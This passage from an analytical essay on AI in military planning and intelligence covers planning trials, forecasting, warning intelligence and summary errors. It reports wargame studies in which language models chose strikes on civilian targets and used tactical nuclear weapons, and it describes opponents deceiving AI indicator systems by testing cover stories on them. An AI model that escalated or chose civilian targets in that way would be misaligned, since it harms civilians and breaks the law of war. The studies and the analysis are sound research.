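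Training explains part of the pattern. Most students had little experience with the tool and struggled to get anything usable from it, and many asked a colleague instead. The few who kept using it in later steps reported better answers, but Chapa and Cantu note that these students may have been unusually persistent.

An earlier trial at another Marine school gave similar impressions. *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning* (Jensen and Tadross, 2023) describes Hermes, an experimental model that the company Scale AI supplied with doctrine and academic writing on deterrence. Hermes answered questions about enemy doctrine well, such as how a country uses its diesel submarines. Language models tended to struggle with distances and counting, but current models are much better with numbers, so this weakness matters little today. The trial produced no scores, and Tadross worked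 for Scale AI.

### Plans that hide a choice

Christopher Denzel, a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan, has described a problem that any scheme for marking briefings would probably miss. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (Denzel, 2026), he writes about using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet inside the Maven Smart System for real campaign planning, mostly on classified networks.

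US Forces Japan has to keep forces ready, manage an alliance, carry out policy and conduct diplomacy, often all at once and under different authorities. When planners used language models to define the command's roles, the models produced several frameworks that grouped the tasks neatly and looked sensible. Each contained an error, usually making one role subordinate to another. A commander who saw only one of these drafts could have approved that ranking without noticing it.

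Suppose, for example, that a force has six guns and must destroy the depot, hold the southern bank and protect the town. A draft that assigns two guns to each task looks fair and complete, but it in effect gives up the bank if two guns are too few to hold it against a brigade. Someone has to ask the commander whether that is acceptable.

Denzel argues that better data or prompts can't fix this, because analysis can't find priorities in the data. Someone with authority has to set them. He admits that staffs liked balanced, defensible plans long before AI. But a coherent plan used to take a staff many hours, which forced the planners to dwell on the difficult issues. With AI, they can have a coherent plan before anyone has raised those issues.

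Putting the commander's priorities in the prompt works when the commander already knows them. Often, though, a commander finds out what matters most by seeing the trade-offs in each option. Planners at US Forces Japan used the models for this. They generated several frameworks, studied where each one failed, and recommended that the commander accept three separate roles instead of forcing them into one. This was a good use of easily produced drafts, but it needed experienced planners to recognise the failures.

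Denzel's article is one man's account, with no measurements and no comparison with what the same staff would have written unaided. Still, the staff-college scores would not reveal the problem he describes, because a tidy briefing that avoids the main decision can look much like a good one.

### How a course-of-action generator works

Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, built a system at the US Army Research Laboratory that turns a mission into complete courses of action. It works like this:

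1. Standing instructions tell the model that it is assisting a commander. They include short excerpts from doctrine and two commands that it can give a unit: move to a point and fight anything on the way, or engage a particular enemy unit.
2. The user supplies the mission, a description of the terrain, and a list of all friendly and enemy units with their positions.
3. The model writes a plan with a name, an overview and one command for every friendly unit.
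4. Software draws the plan on a map. The user asks for changes in ordinary language, and the model rewrites it.
5. After the user approves the plan, the software plays it out in the computer game *StarCraft II* and counts the results.

The instructions also require the model to explain why its plan is feasible, suitable and worth the risk. Staffs use the same criteria to compare options. Here the model writes both the plan and its justification, so the justification is not an independent assessment of the plan.

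Goecks and Waytowich tested the system with GPT-4-Turbo in a scenario where 16 friendly units had to cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. They ran each of five plans ten times for every version of the system. Without human feedback, the text-only version beat the earlier AI methods on average. After feedback, the best version came within 3.4 percent of a human expert's average score.

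That is impressive for a system that writes a plan in seconds, but the experimenters contributed more than "feedback" suggests, because their instructions contained a good part of the plan. They gave the same two instructions every time. One was for both aircraft units to attack the enemy's aircraft. The other was to send only the scout to one bridge and split most of the remaining force into two groups, each heading for the enemy artillery.

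In another respect, the comparison put the model at a disadvantage. The model gave each unit one order at the start, whereas the human expert controlled the units with a mouse and keyboard throughout the battle. Goecks and Waytowich think this may be why the model's plans lost more friendly units than the other methods. A real force would change its orders as the battle developed, so the plans are probably not as weak as those losses suggest.

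The score itself is simple. Each unit that crosses a bridge earns 10 points, and so does each enemy unit destroyed. Each friendly unit lost costs 10 points, as does each retreat back across a bridge. Consider two invented results:

| | Units across | Enemy destroyed | Friendly lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 16 | 17 | 10 | 230 |
| Plan B | 12 | 10 | 2 | 200 |

Plan A gets the better score, although it leaves the commander with 6 units and plan B leaves 14. If another enemy brigade is waiting behind the first, most commanders would want plan B. The scoring rules that Goecks and Waytowich list also give no points for taking the objective, which was the purpose of the mission, and they don't count civilians, ammunition or time. All of these could be added, but whoever writes the scoring formula would then have to decide how many tanks a bridge or a village is worth, and that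 decision would apply to every later plan.

The test left out most of the intelligence work as well. The model received the exact position of every enemy unit, and the enemy followed a fixed script, defending set positions and flying a set patrol. In the depot case, by contrast, the analysts' whole problem was that they didn't know what was in the sheds.

Park and colleagues propose a system meant to deal with this. A language model extracts the tasks and purpose from the higher headquarters' order, while other software builds layered maps of terrain and weather. A model trained on enemy doctrine then places enemy units according to that doctrine, for example with artillery behind hills, and adjusts the positions to the actual ground. Next it adds the units that observers have seen and estimates where the rest are. The map shows observed units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines.

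The dashed lines are a sensible caveat, but it could get lost in the next step, when the system simulates a battle between each friendly option and the enemy's most likely course of action. The system then recommends an option based on its chance of success, expected losses and reliability. The simulation requires a position for every gun, and a result such as "70 percent chance of success" looks the same whether someone has seen the guns or the software has estimated their positions. An enemy that knows the system uses its doctrine can also put its guns somewhere else.

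Testing plans only against the most likely enemy action is also risky, because if the depot is a decoy, the plan with the best score may defend the wrong crossing. Running the same plans against the second and third most likely actions would reduce that risk, and software could do it quickly. Park and colleagues want the system to explain its recommendations and a human commander to make the final decision. They report no test results and leave validation to future work.

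### Choices about force

A plan can be coherent and still be unlawful or reckless. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested this by simulating air conflicts among six invented nations, all played by the same model in each run. In each of 14 turns, every nation chose up to three actions from a list of 30. Fifteen of the actions were strikes, five each on military targets, dual-use targets such as power stations, and civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Striking a purely civilian target breaks the principle of distinction, which requires armed forces to direct attacks only at military objectives.

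| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Average civilian strikes per run |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about a sixth | 0.90 |

Each model had 30 runs of up to 252 choices each, so even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target only about 1.4 percent of the time. At that rate, an officer could check dozens of proposals and find nothing wrong. The strikes also became more harmful as the conflicts went on. Drinkall estimates that the average strike on a dual-use or civilian target caused 16.5 civilian casualties in the early turns and 27.7 in the late ones. He based these values on a few past attacks of each kind and warns against treating them as predictions.

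*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and higher stakes. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Its options ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

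None of the models picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly. The mildest choice any of them made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 percent of choices. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when a rule that simulated accidents made its already extreme choices more extreme. Some of the paper's footnotes describe those two cases as GPT-5.2's own choice, but the main text makes clear that they were accidents.

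The effect of deadlines may matter more to a planning staff than the total number of times models used nuclear weapons, because requests from a headquarters usually come with a deadline. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every time. In games with one, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won 75 percent. Payne used deadlines only in particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effects of other scenario details. Still, a small change in the description of a problem may have produced very different behaviour.

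These results are not forecasts of what a military staff would do. The models played heads of government, and all of Payne's games ended with a winner. A model in a headquarters gets a request for options from an officer who can reject all of them. Drinkall acknowledges that a list with so many strikes on it may have encouraged aggression, and he had no human players for comparison. People also escalate in war games. An earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, which Payne cites, compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive, but how the experimenters framed the scenario also strongly influenced them.

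So the simulations are more useful for deciding what an agency should test than for predicting how wars would go. An office could give a model the same planning problem with and without a deadline and compare the options. It could also check whether those options include waiting or withdrawing when nobody has asked for them. If they don't, a standing instruction to include such an option may be enough. The choice of supplier also matters, because Drinkall's models differed more from one another than each did from region to region.

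### What better models would change

Every model named in these studies, including the ones Payne used, has a successor, so most of the drafting and planning scores probably understate what a current model can do. It is harder to say how the findings on force would change, because a more capable model isn't necessarily more cautious.

| Study | Models | What a better model might fix | What would remain |
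|---|---|---|---|
| Nitzl and colleagues | A language model from 2024 or earlier | Weak results on longer arguments | Facts that are in none of the articles |
| Small Wars Journal | GPT-4.1 equivalents | Missing maps and diagrams | A score that rewards resemblance |
| Denzel | Mainly Claude Sonnet | Clumsy or shallow frameworks | Priorities that nobody has set |
| Goecks and Waytowich | GPT-4-Turbo | Poor use of units | Enemy positions that nobody has seen |
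| Drinkall | GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5, LLaMA-3.1 | Strikes on obviously civilian targets | Doubt about what a building is used for |

Models could become good at some of the work in the last column. A strong model may flag that nobody has confirmed what is in the sheds and suggest a new satellite pass. An office whose model did this analytic work reliably would need fewer people for it. But a satellite would still have to collect the images, and the record that names the truck driver may be in a file that the model has no permission to open. A model might also ask the commander whether the bank matters more than the town, but the commander would still have to answer.

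To find out whether models do analysis well enough to replace people, an agency would have to give the same questions to analysts alone, a model alone, and analysts with a model. None of the experiments on intelligence analysis described here made this comparison. Old cases make poor test material because the model may have learned the outcome in training, as with Khan Shaykhun. Questions about future events avoid this problem and don't need a panel of experts to supply the answers.

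## Whether models can warn of an attack

AI systems now do about as well as very good human forecasters in forecasting tournaments. But the second premise of the case for replacement also covers warning intelligence, which requires more than forecasting. Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, a short study for the US National Intelligence University, reviewed decades of definitions and found three recurring ideas: a warning is a communication, it arrives in time to act on, and it persuades. Proctor quotes Cynthia Grabo, an influential early writer on the subject, who held that a warning doesn't exist until the policymaker has received it and knows he has been warned. By that standard, a 30 percent chance of invasion entered on a forecasting website, or placed in paragraph nine of a long report, is a forecast but not yet a warning.

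Attacks are also very rare, and the opponent tries to hide them, a problem that hurricane forecasters don't face.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose that 1 week in 500 comes just before an attack, or about one week every ten years. A system flags 90 percent of those weeks and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others, which sounds accurate. If it watches 50 borders for 1,000 weeks each, it covers 50,000 weeks in all:

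- 100 of those weeks come before an attack, and the system flags 90 of them.
- 49,900 don't, and the system flags 998 of them.

Only 90 of the 1,088 alarms, about 8 percent, come before an attack. Catching every attack would barely help, since it would raise the figure to 9 percent. Reducing the false alarms helps much more:

| Ordinary weeks wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that precede an attack |
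|---|---|---|
| 2% | 998 | 8% |
| 1% | 499 | 15% |
| 0.5% | about 250 | 27% |
| 0.1% | about 50 | 64% |

The table assumes that the system still catches 90 percent of attacks. In practice, the easiest way to reduce false alarms is to require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, which means missing more attacks. If the system had a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate but caught only 40 percent of attacks, 44 percent of its alarms would be real.

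An alarm with an 8 percent chance of being right is still useful, because the chance of an attack was 0.2 percent before it. It justifies cancelling leave or moving a satellite, but probably not calling up the reserves, and certainly not striking first. Engelsberg Ideas' *Wise warnings matter even more in this age of pandemics and big data* argues that any system relying on probabilities will miss the moment to warn, because the dangerous event is always unlikely. This seems too strong, since a low probability can justify acting when the precaution is minor and the loss would be enormous. But the system has to report the probability, and someone has to decide in advance what each level justifies.

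False alarms can weaken people's response to later warnings. At a 2 percent rate, one border produces about one false alarm a year, so a commander on a three-year tour will probably see three false alarms and no attack. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing note on public warnings, reports that people usually respond just as well after a false alarm if they understand why it happened. But for hazards with a high proportion of false alarms, warnings become less effective over time at getting people to prepare.

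It is harder to explain why a predicted attack didn't happen than why a predicted storm didn't arrive. A meteorologist can show that the storm turned north, but an analyst often can't tell whether the enemy never meant to attack or called it off after seeing the defenders prepare. In the second case, the warning worked but was still recorded as a false alarm.

### Results against human forecasters

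Human forecasters were clearly ahead of AI systems until recently. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), which summarises analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, covers four quarterly contests between mid-2024 and mid-2025. A team of the platform's best forecasters beat a team of the best AI systems every time, although one of the four leads was small enough to be due to chance. Their lead was largest in the last contest. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems could overtake these forecasters by mid-2027.

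The gap closed faster than that on at least one test. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with the superforecasters. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable with time.

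On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours with a couple of thousand dollars' worth of computing and data. The people who enter the cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head contests.

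Even with those reservations, this is a large change in about a year, and it matters to agencies partly because AI forecasts are much cheaper. An answer from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, the Hindustan Times reports, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. An agency could request a forecast for every border every morning, which no warning staff could produce.

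ELIAMEP's *AI and ML as a Strategic Force Multiplier*, an essay from a Greek think tank, explains why optimists expect AI to prevent surprises. It argues that past failures often happened because agencies did a poor job of combining information they already had. AI systems are best at reading everything and putting it together.

### Why tournament skill may not carry over

Someone had already chosen the questions in the September cup, which included the price of Brent crude and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of one ship. Much of the work of warning is thinking of the right question, and few people are asking it before a surprise attack. Models may be starting to do this work. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* quotes the co-founder of Mantic, a forecasting company that has worked for the British government, as saying that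 the most advanced models can now write their own questions.

Average scores also barely reflect skill at warning. Many contests use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. In the border example, a forecaster who says 0.2 percent every week and never warns anyone scores 0.00200. One who uses the alarms perfectly, saying 8.3 percent after an alarm and 0.02 percent otherwise, scores 0.00185, a difference of 0.00015. In October 2025, the gap between superforecasters and GPT-4.5 on ForecastBench was 0.02, more than a hundred times as large. A system could therefore rise in the rankings without getting better at spotting attacks.

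*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) tested whether two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, could predict if deaths in real conflicts would rise more than 30 percent above a country's recent level in the next 30 days. In Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, which had the most English-language news coverage per violent event, GPT-4o predicted no such rise in all 120 cases. It was right in 115 cases (96 percent) but missed all five escalations, including Israel's in October 2023. In the seven least-covered countries, Llama predicted a rise in all 210 cases. A simple statistical formula that used recent violence and ignored the country's name caught all five escalations that GPT-4o missed, but also produced about 17 false alarms.

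The formula had an advantage because the models got only a country and a date. When Nemkova added three months of event counts, GPT-4o caught three of the five but did worse overall. Both models are also well behind current ones, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a model an agency could buy today would perform. The 96 percent is useful to remember when a supplier quotes an accuracy figure.

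Developers can make this problem worse without meaning to. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which presents a statistical model of conflict deaths, points out that a model built to minimise its average error is unlikely to predict the start of a conflict, because a wrong prediction of such a rare event adds too much error compared with what a right one removes. The paper suggests giving the model a large reward for correctly predicting a new conflict. That would probably help, but the size of the reward determines how many false alarms there will be, so a commander should have a say in setting it.

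Tournament systems may also get help that a warning staff wouldn't have. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction platforms, and entrants see the current market price. *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis by Dominus (2026), found that as of 11 August none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten that price, and 442 had done worse. Matching a crowd of informed people is useful, but a market price wouldn't reflect what an enemy general wrote the night before. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions resolved so far lean towards short time spans and automatically generated data questions. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a reason to look for flaws, but this claim is easy to check.

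Commanders also need to know how the enemy will react to their response, since mobilising might deter an attack or provoke one. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on "if this, then what" questions. The institute is preparing a new test.

### The eve of the Iran war

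Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, tested models on a more realistic warning problem. They gave several models, all of which had finished training before the crisis, the public news up to 27 February 2026, the day before the United States and Israel struck Iran. When asked whether a US strike was likely, the models answered that one could be imminent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the military build-up had grown too large for Washington to back down without losing credibility.

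On the separate question of whether the United States might put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of force, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash now gave a lot of weight to Omani mediators' reports of "significant progress" in talks at Geneva, and treated the build-up mainly as leverage. Claude's assessment did not change. Two of the models thus gave a calmer assessment of the same news because the question was different, and an officer who asked only about diplomacy could have been reassured.

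This is the best public evidence that language models can assess a crisis sensibly, but it doesn't show how often they raise false alarms. Li and colleagues picked the date knowing an attack followed. Measuring the false-alarm rate would require testing the models on news from many tense weeks that ended quietly. Newspapers had also reported the build-up. An attacker who relies on surprise leaves much less for a model to read, and secret reporting may consist of a few intercepts whose value depends on who was speaking and whether he knew someone was listening.

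### Deceiving an indicator system

An opponent can defeat an automated indicator system by making the warning signs routine, without hiding anything. Suppose the system raises an alarm when troops mass near a border, which happens in 90 percent of weeks before an attack and 2 percent of ordinary weeks. Over 50,000 weeks, 100 of them before an attack, it would give 90 correct alarms and 998 false ones, so about 8 percent of alarms would precede an attack. If the opponent then holds exercises near the border until troops mass in 20 percent of ordinary weeks, false alarms rise to 9,980 and that share falls to less than 1 percent. Retraining the system on the new data would lead it to treat massed troops as normal.

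An opponent has more ways to deceive a system that reads text. A negotiator can easily make encouraging remarks, and the answers about Geneva suggest that some models would take them seriously. An opponent who can buy the same commercial model, or a similar one, can also test a cover story on it and revise the story until the model doesn't predict an attack. Cover stories deceive people too, but an opponent can't test them repeatedly on the other side's analysts beforehand.

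Agencies can make deception harder by keeping their indicators secret, using several unrelated models, and paying someone to argue that the latest exercise is preparation for a real attack. It is hard to know how well these defences work, because the studies of AI agents that Palmieri and colleagues reviewed lacked tests against deception.

### Would a model have helped?

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Israeli intelligence had assumed that neither country would attack without the other, and that they would wait until they had missiles that could threaten Israeli airfields and cities, as well as Soviet air defences to hold off Israel's air force. It called this assumption "the conception" (Cooper, *AI and Intelligence Analysis*, 2024). Analysts judged each new report by whether it fitted the assumption.

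Israel's reporting was good. King Hussein of Jordan warned Israel in late September, and at the start of October a junior intelligence officer wrote that Egypt's exercise might be cover for an attack, but his superior didn't pass the paper on. Egypt had repeatedly called up and released reservists that year, which made the preparations look routine. Israel had also raised its readiness in the spring for an attack that didn't happen.

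A model that read only the raw reports might have given them more weight. But an agency would normally also give it the finished assessments, which contained the conception. Cooper warns that models can pick up biases from old intelligence products and spread them. It would have been better to tell the model to assume that the conception was wrong and list what the reports would then mean. That would have taken minutes and might have produced something like the junior officer's paper, though someone senior would still have had to read it.

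In 1981 the KGB began a worldwide search, known as the RYAN programme, for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear first strike. Officers abroad worked through lists of indicators, such as lights burning late in government buildings, and a computer model weighed thousands of military, political and economic factors. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that Moscow asked for alarming reports and officers sent them even though they didn't believe them. Moscow took these reports as confirmation and asked for more. Historians still disagree about how close this brought the two sides to war during a NATO exercise in November 1983.

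A language model might have caught some of the more obvious mistakes, such as Moscow wanting its London officers to watch the price paid to blood donors when Britain doesn't pay its donors. But the main problem was that the reports came from people whose superiors rewarded alarm. A more capable model working from those reports could have written a more convincing false warning, and in Payne's simulated crises models showed little sign of restraint. Software could have helped by tracing how many reports answered the same instruction from Moscow. Like the accounts of the two informants with one truck driver, those reports weren't independent.

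Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 killed about 1,200 people. In November, the New York Times reported that Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan for such an attack more than a year before it happened. In July 2023, an analyst in Israel's signals-intelligence unit warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel praised her work but dismissed the scenario as imaginary. Soldiers who watched the border through cameras have also said their superiors ignored their reports.

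A language model is well suited to comparing exercises with captured plans, and could check every exercise against every plan in the archive. In this case, though, an analyst had already made the match. Software might have helped by sending it to several senior people at once, so that one colonel couldn't stop it. But if the software sent them every match, they would receive a great many, and most would lead to nothing. We also can't know whether the colonel would have been more likely to believe a computer than the analyst.

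### People fail at warning too

Supporters of replacement can fairly say that people performed poorly in these cases. Betts's *Surprise Attack*, a study of mid-twentieth-century wars, argues that surprise attacks succeed because political leaders don't believe the warnings, rather than because intelligence services fail to give them. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* cites the Korean War, the Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan as cases where US intelligence gave a clear warning, but leaders pursuing other policies didn't widely recognise it.

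If Betts is right, better analysis will prevent fewer surprise attacks than optimists hope, whether analysts or software produce it. Replacing analysts with software might make leaders harder to persuade, since a sceptical leader could no longer question the analysts in person. But leaders who suspect their analysts of having an agenda could be easier to persuade if they believe software has none.

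Famous failures are a misleading sample of human performance. Successes such as thwarted attacks are far more numerous but get less attention, according to an episode of the US Army War College's podcast War Room with Betts. The failures also look more avoidable afterwards, when everyone knows which of the thousands of reports mattered. So the human rates of missed attacks and false alarms are about as uncertain as the models'.

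In a fair comparison, the software and the warning staff would each record a probability for the same 50 borders every week, before anyone knows the outcome. With the rates used above, a year would include about 52 false alarms from the software, enough for a decent estimate of its false alarm rate, but only about five attacks. Even after two years, the agency couldn't reliably tell a system that catches 90 percent of attacks from one that catches 70 percent.

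During that time the agency would need to keep more people than its designated warning staff. The editor's note to Davis (2003), a CIA paper on strategic warning, quotes agency guidance that "every analyst is a warning analyst". For example, someone whose job is to count ammunition depots may be the person who notices that a brigade has stopped sending its trucks home at weekends.

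## What is lost when planners act on summaries of classified reports

The third premise of the case for replacing analysts is that a model's output contains what a planner needs. An observation like the one about the brigade's trucks usually reaches a planner after several steps, as a line in a paragraph condensed from longer reports. Knowing what those reports should contain helps in judging what the paragraph loses.

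### What a finished report carries

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, sets the requirements in two directives. The first, Intelligence Community Directive 203, is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). ODNI has amended it since, for instance to require yearly training, and according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*, the director approved the standards again in June 2023. Under Directive 203, a report should tell its reader:

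- how good the sources are, including their access, their motives and the age of their information;
- how likely the judgment is to be right, and how confident the analyst is in the basis for it;
- which statements are information, which are assumptions and which are judgments;
- what else could explain the evidence, and what new signs would change the assessment;
- whether the judgment has changed since the last report;
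- whether another agency disagrees.

The words for likelihood have fixed meanings. "Unlikely" means a 20 to 45 percent chance, "likely" 55 to 80 percent, and "very likely" 80 to 95 percent. Confidence is a separate measure of the quality of the evidence and reasoning. An analyst can be highly confident that a coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, yet have little confidence in an estimate that an enemy has a 90 percent chance of attacking. To keep readers from confusing the two, analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The depot analyst, who wrote with moderate confidence that the sheds probably hold ammunition, would have to split that finding into two sentences, which anyone shortening the report will be tempted to rejoin.

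Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires a numbered endnote for each judgment that depends on a source. The endnote gives the originator, the date, an identifier for retrieving the source and a description of anything that affects its credibility. The description should also say if the information is much older than the document it appears in. The endnote should point to the most original usable source rather than to a later report that repeats it. ODNI also strongly encourages a short statement about the sources as a whole, including which of them really corroborate or contradict one another. A reader of the depot report would learn about the truck driver here.

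These requirements have gaps that particularly affect military headquarters. In a crisis or a fast-moving operation, an agency may release a report without full sourcing and reissue it with the sourcing up to 30 days later. The 2026 air campaign against Iran lasted 38 days, according to The Cipher Brief, so full sourcing for a report from the first week could have arrived when the campaign was almost over. Directive 206 also applies only to designated types of product that an agency's own analysts create and the agency reviews. If a planner asks a chatbot to condense ten reports for a briefing, the directive probably doesn't cover the summary.

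### American rules for AI-generated intelligence

ODNI signed a standard on citing public and commercial information, including AI-powered services, on 2 December 2024, Federal News Network reported. It posted the standard on its public website the following March (ODNI, 2025). According to MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data AI Services Guidelines*, the standard also covers generative AI tools. Because it is about open sources, it doesn't settle how to cite a model's summary of intercepts and informants' reports.

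Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it. Intelligence staff remain responsible for analysis that draws on AI, and must be able to challenge and reject the AI's findings. Where relevant, agencies must design their AI so that staff can follow Directives 203 and 206, which cover analytic standards and sourcing, and keep outputs traceable to inputs "to the maximum extent practicable".

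These are sensible rules, but a planner who sees a watermark learns only that software wrote the text, not that the model left out the farm workers. Whoever builds the system also has a lot of room to decide what counts as "practicable."

Directive 505 relied on National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden issued in October 2024, for its minimum risk-management practices. In June 2026 President Trump rescinded and replaced that memorandum, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that he also rescinded the associated guidance. The labelling and traceability rules don't depend on the old memorandum in the same way, because they are in the text of Directive 505 itself. It is unclear whether ODNI has revised the directive since then.

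CIA analysts are still experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite AI-enabled insights, according to Ellis, the agency's deputy director. The Cipher Brief lists open questions, including how much confidence to place in a machine-generated finding and how to separate a model's synthesis from a person's judgment. It argues that agencies should keep the rigour of their existing standards but redesign them, because they assume that people do the work.

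### Six faults in one sentence

Suppose a model condenses the depot file into one line for a briefing slide: "Multiple sources confirm that the sheds hold 152 mm artillery shells." The line is clear and short, but it has six faults.

| Fault | What happened | Possible effect on the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Invented detail | No report gave a calibre. | Planners work out the wrong range for the enemy's guns. |
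| Dropped caveat | The driver was badly placed to know what was in the crates. | A guess about crates counts as a sighting of shells. |
| Lost date | The story is eleven days old. | Aircraft strike empty sheds. |
| Merged sources | One driver's story, told by two informants, became "multiple sources". | The claim looks corroborated. |
| False certainty | "Probably" became "confirm". | The commander skips another satellite pass. |
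| Omission | The farm workers and the decoy theory are gone. | Nobody prepares for civilians or a northern crossing. |

*Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025), a survey of the research, distinguishes output that contradicts its source from output that adds something the source doesn't contain. The calibre is an addition. It might be right, because 152 mm is a common size for Soviet-designed guns and would have appeared often in the model's training data. But nobody had looked inside a crate, and a planner would reasonably take a named calibre as a sign that someone had.

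Summaries can easily lose dates because an intelligence report has at least two, the date of the observation and the date the report was issued. A report issued this morning may describe trucks seen last week. A summary that keeps only the issue date makes the sighting look recent, even though the date is correct.

Errors from false certainty add up over many decisions. If "probably" means a 65 percent chance, 20 strikes on sites like this one will hit about 7 that hold no ammunition. A commander who takes "confirm" to mean 95 percent would expect about one such mistake in the 20 strikes.

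Omissions are the hardest faults to notice, since nothing in the shortened text points to them. Daniel Suitor is a former targeting analyst who now works for Legion Intelligence, which sells AI software to intelligence agencies. In ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle* (2026), he explains that an analyst may paste only the body of a report into an AI tool. The analyst knows what she left out, but the reviewer who gets the result doesn't. Suitor wants five things to stay attached to the work as it changes hands: the customer's original question, the source context, the evidence for and against, the earlier judgments, and a record of what the AI proposed and a person accepted or rejected. His company has an interest in this diagnosis, but the problem doesn't depend on whose software an office uses.

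### Error rates from other kinds of document

The published error rates for AI summaries come from documents very different from intelligence reports. In *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries*, Nirujan, Patil and colleagues (2026) studied summaries of software fault reports from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. They gave 80 reports to Llama 3.2, a language model from 2024, and asked for three sections: how to reproduce the fault, what happened, and what should have happened. They told the model not to invent anything and to write "Not specified" where a report lacked the information. Three of the researchers then labelled the results independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

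About 47.9 percent of the results omitted information they should have included, and 12.3 percent contained fabricated information. The paper's abstract gives these as shares of summaries, but the text elsewhere refers to segments of summaries. Segments seem more likely, because no whole number of summaries out of 80 comes to 47.9 percent. If so, the share of whole summaries with at least one fault would be higher.

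The software an agency would buy today would probably have a lower rate, because Llama 3.2 is well behind current models and the experimenters capped some summaries at 90 tokens, or roughly 70 words, which forces a model to omit information. Other differences suggest a higher rate for military summaries. Everything about a Firefox fault was in one report, whose author had no reason to lie, whereas the depot file contains conflicting accounts and the enemy may have staged the evidence. The 48 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a military summary would be incomplete.

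Missing information was about four times as common as fabrication, and that pattern may carry over better than the exact numbers. Yet tests of AI systems often concentrate on invented facts. An agency that tested only for those could approve a tool that regularly omits caveats. The 4 percent hallucination rate that Palmieri and colleagues found in their review of open-source intelligence likewise doesn't measure how much true and important material was missing.

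### How a caveat disappears

A headquarters often summarises summaries. The caveat about the driver might have to pass through an agency's assessment, the headquarters' daily digest and the commander's slide. If each step has a 90 percent chance of keeping the caveat, it reaches the commander with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so it is lost about 27 percent of the time.

The 0.9 is an assumption, and nobody in the studies described here measured it. The chance of losing the caveat falls to 14 percent if each step keeps it 95 percent of the time, and rises to 49 percent if each step keeps it 80 percent of the time. If a report had four caveats and each survived independently of the others, all four would arrive only 28 percent of the time at the original rate. They probably wouldn't be independent, because a strict word limit may remove all of them at once, while a standing rule to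 mention civilians would protect only the one about civilians.

Writing every version from the original reports would keep the loss at 10 percent, because the caveat would pass through only one summary. A staff officer preparing the commander's slide has no time to reread the whole file, but a model could do so in seconds. However, the model would need access to the original reports at every level of command, which secrecy often rules out.

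### One driver in five reports

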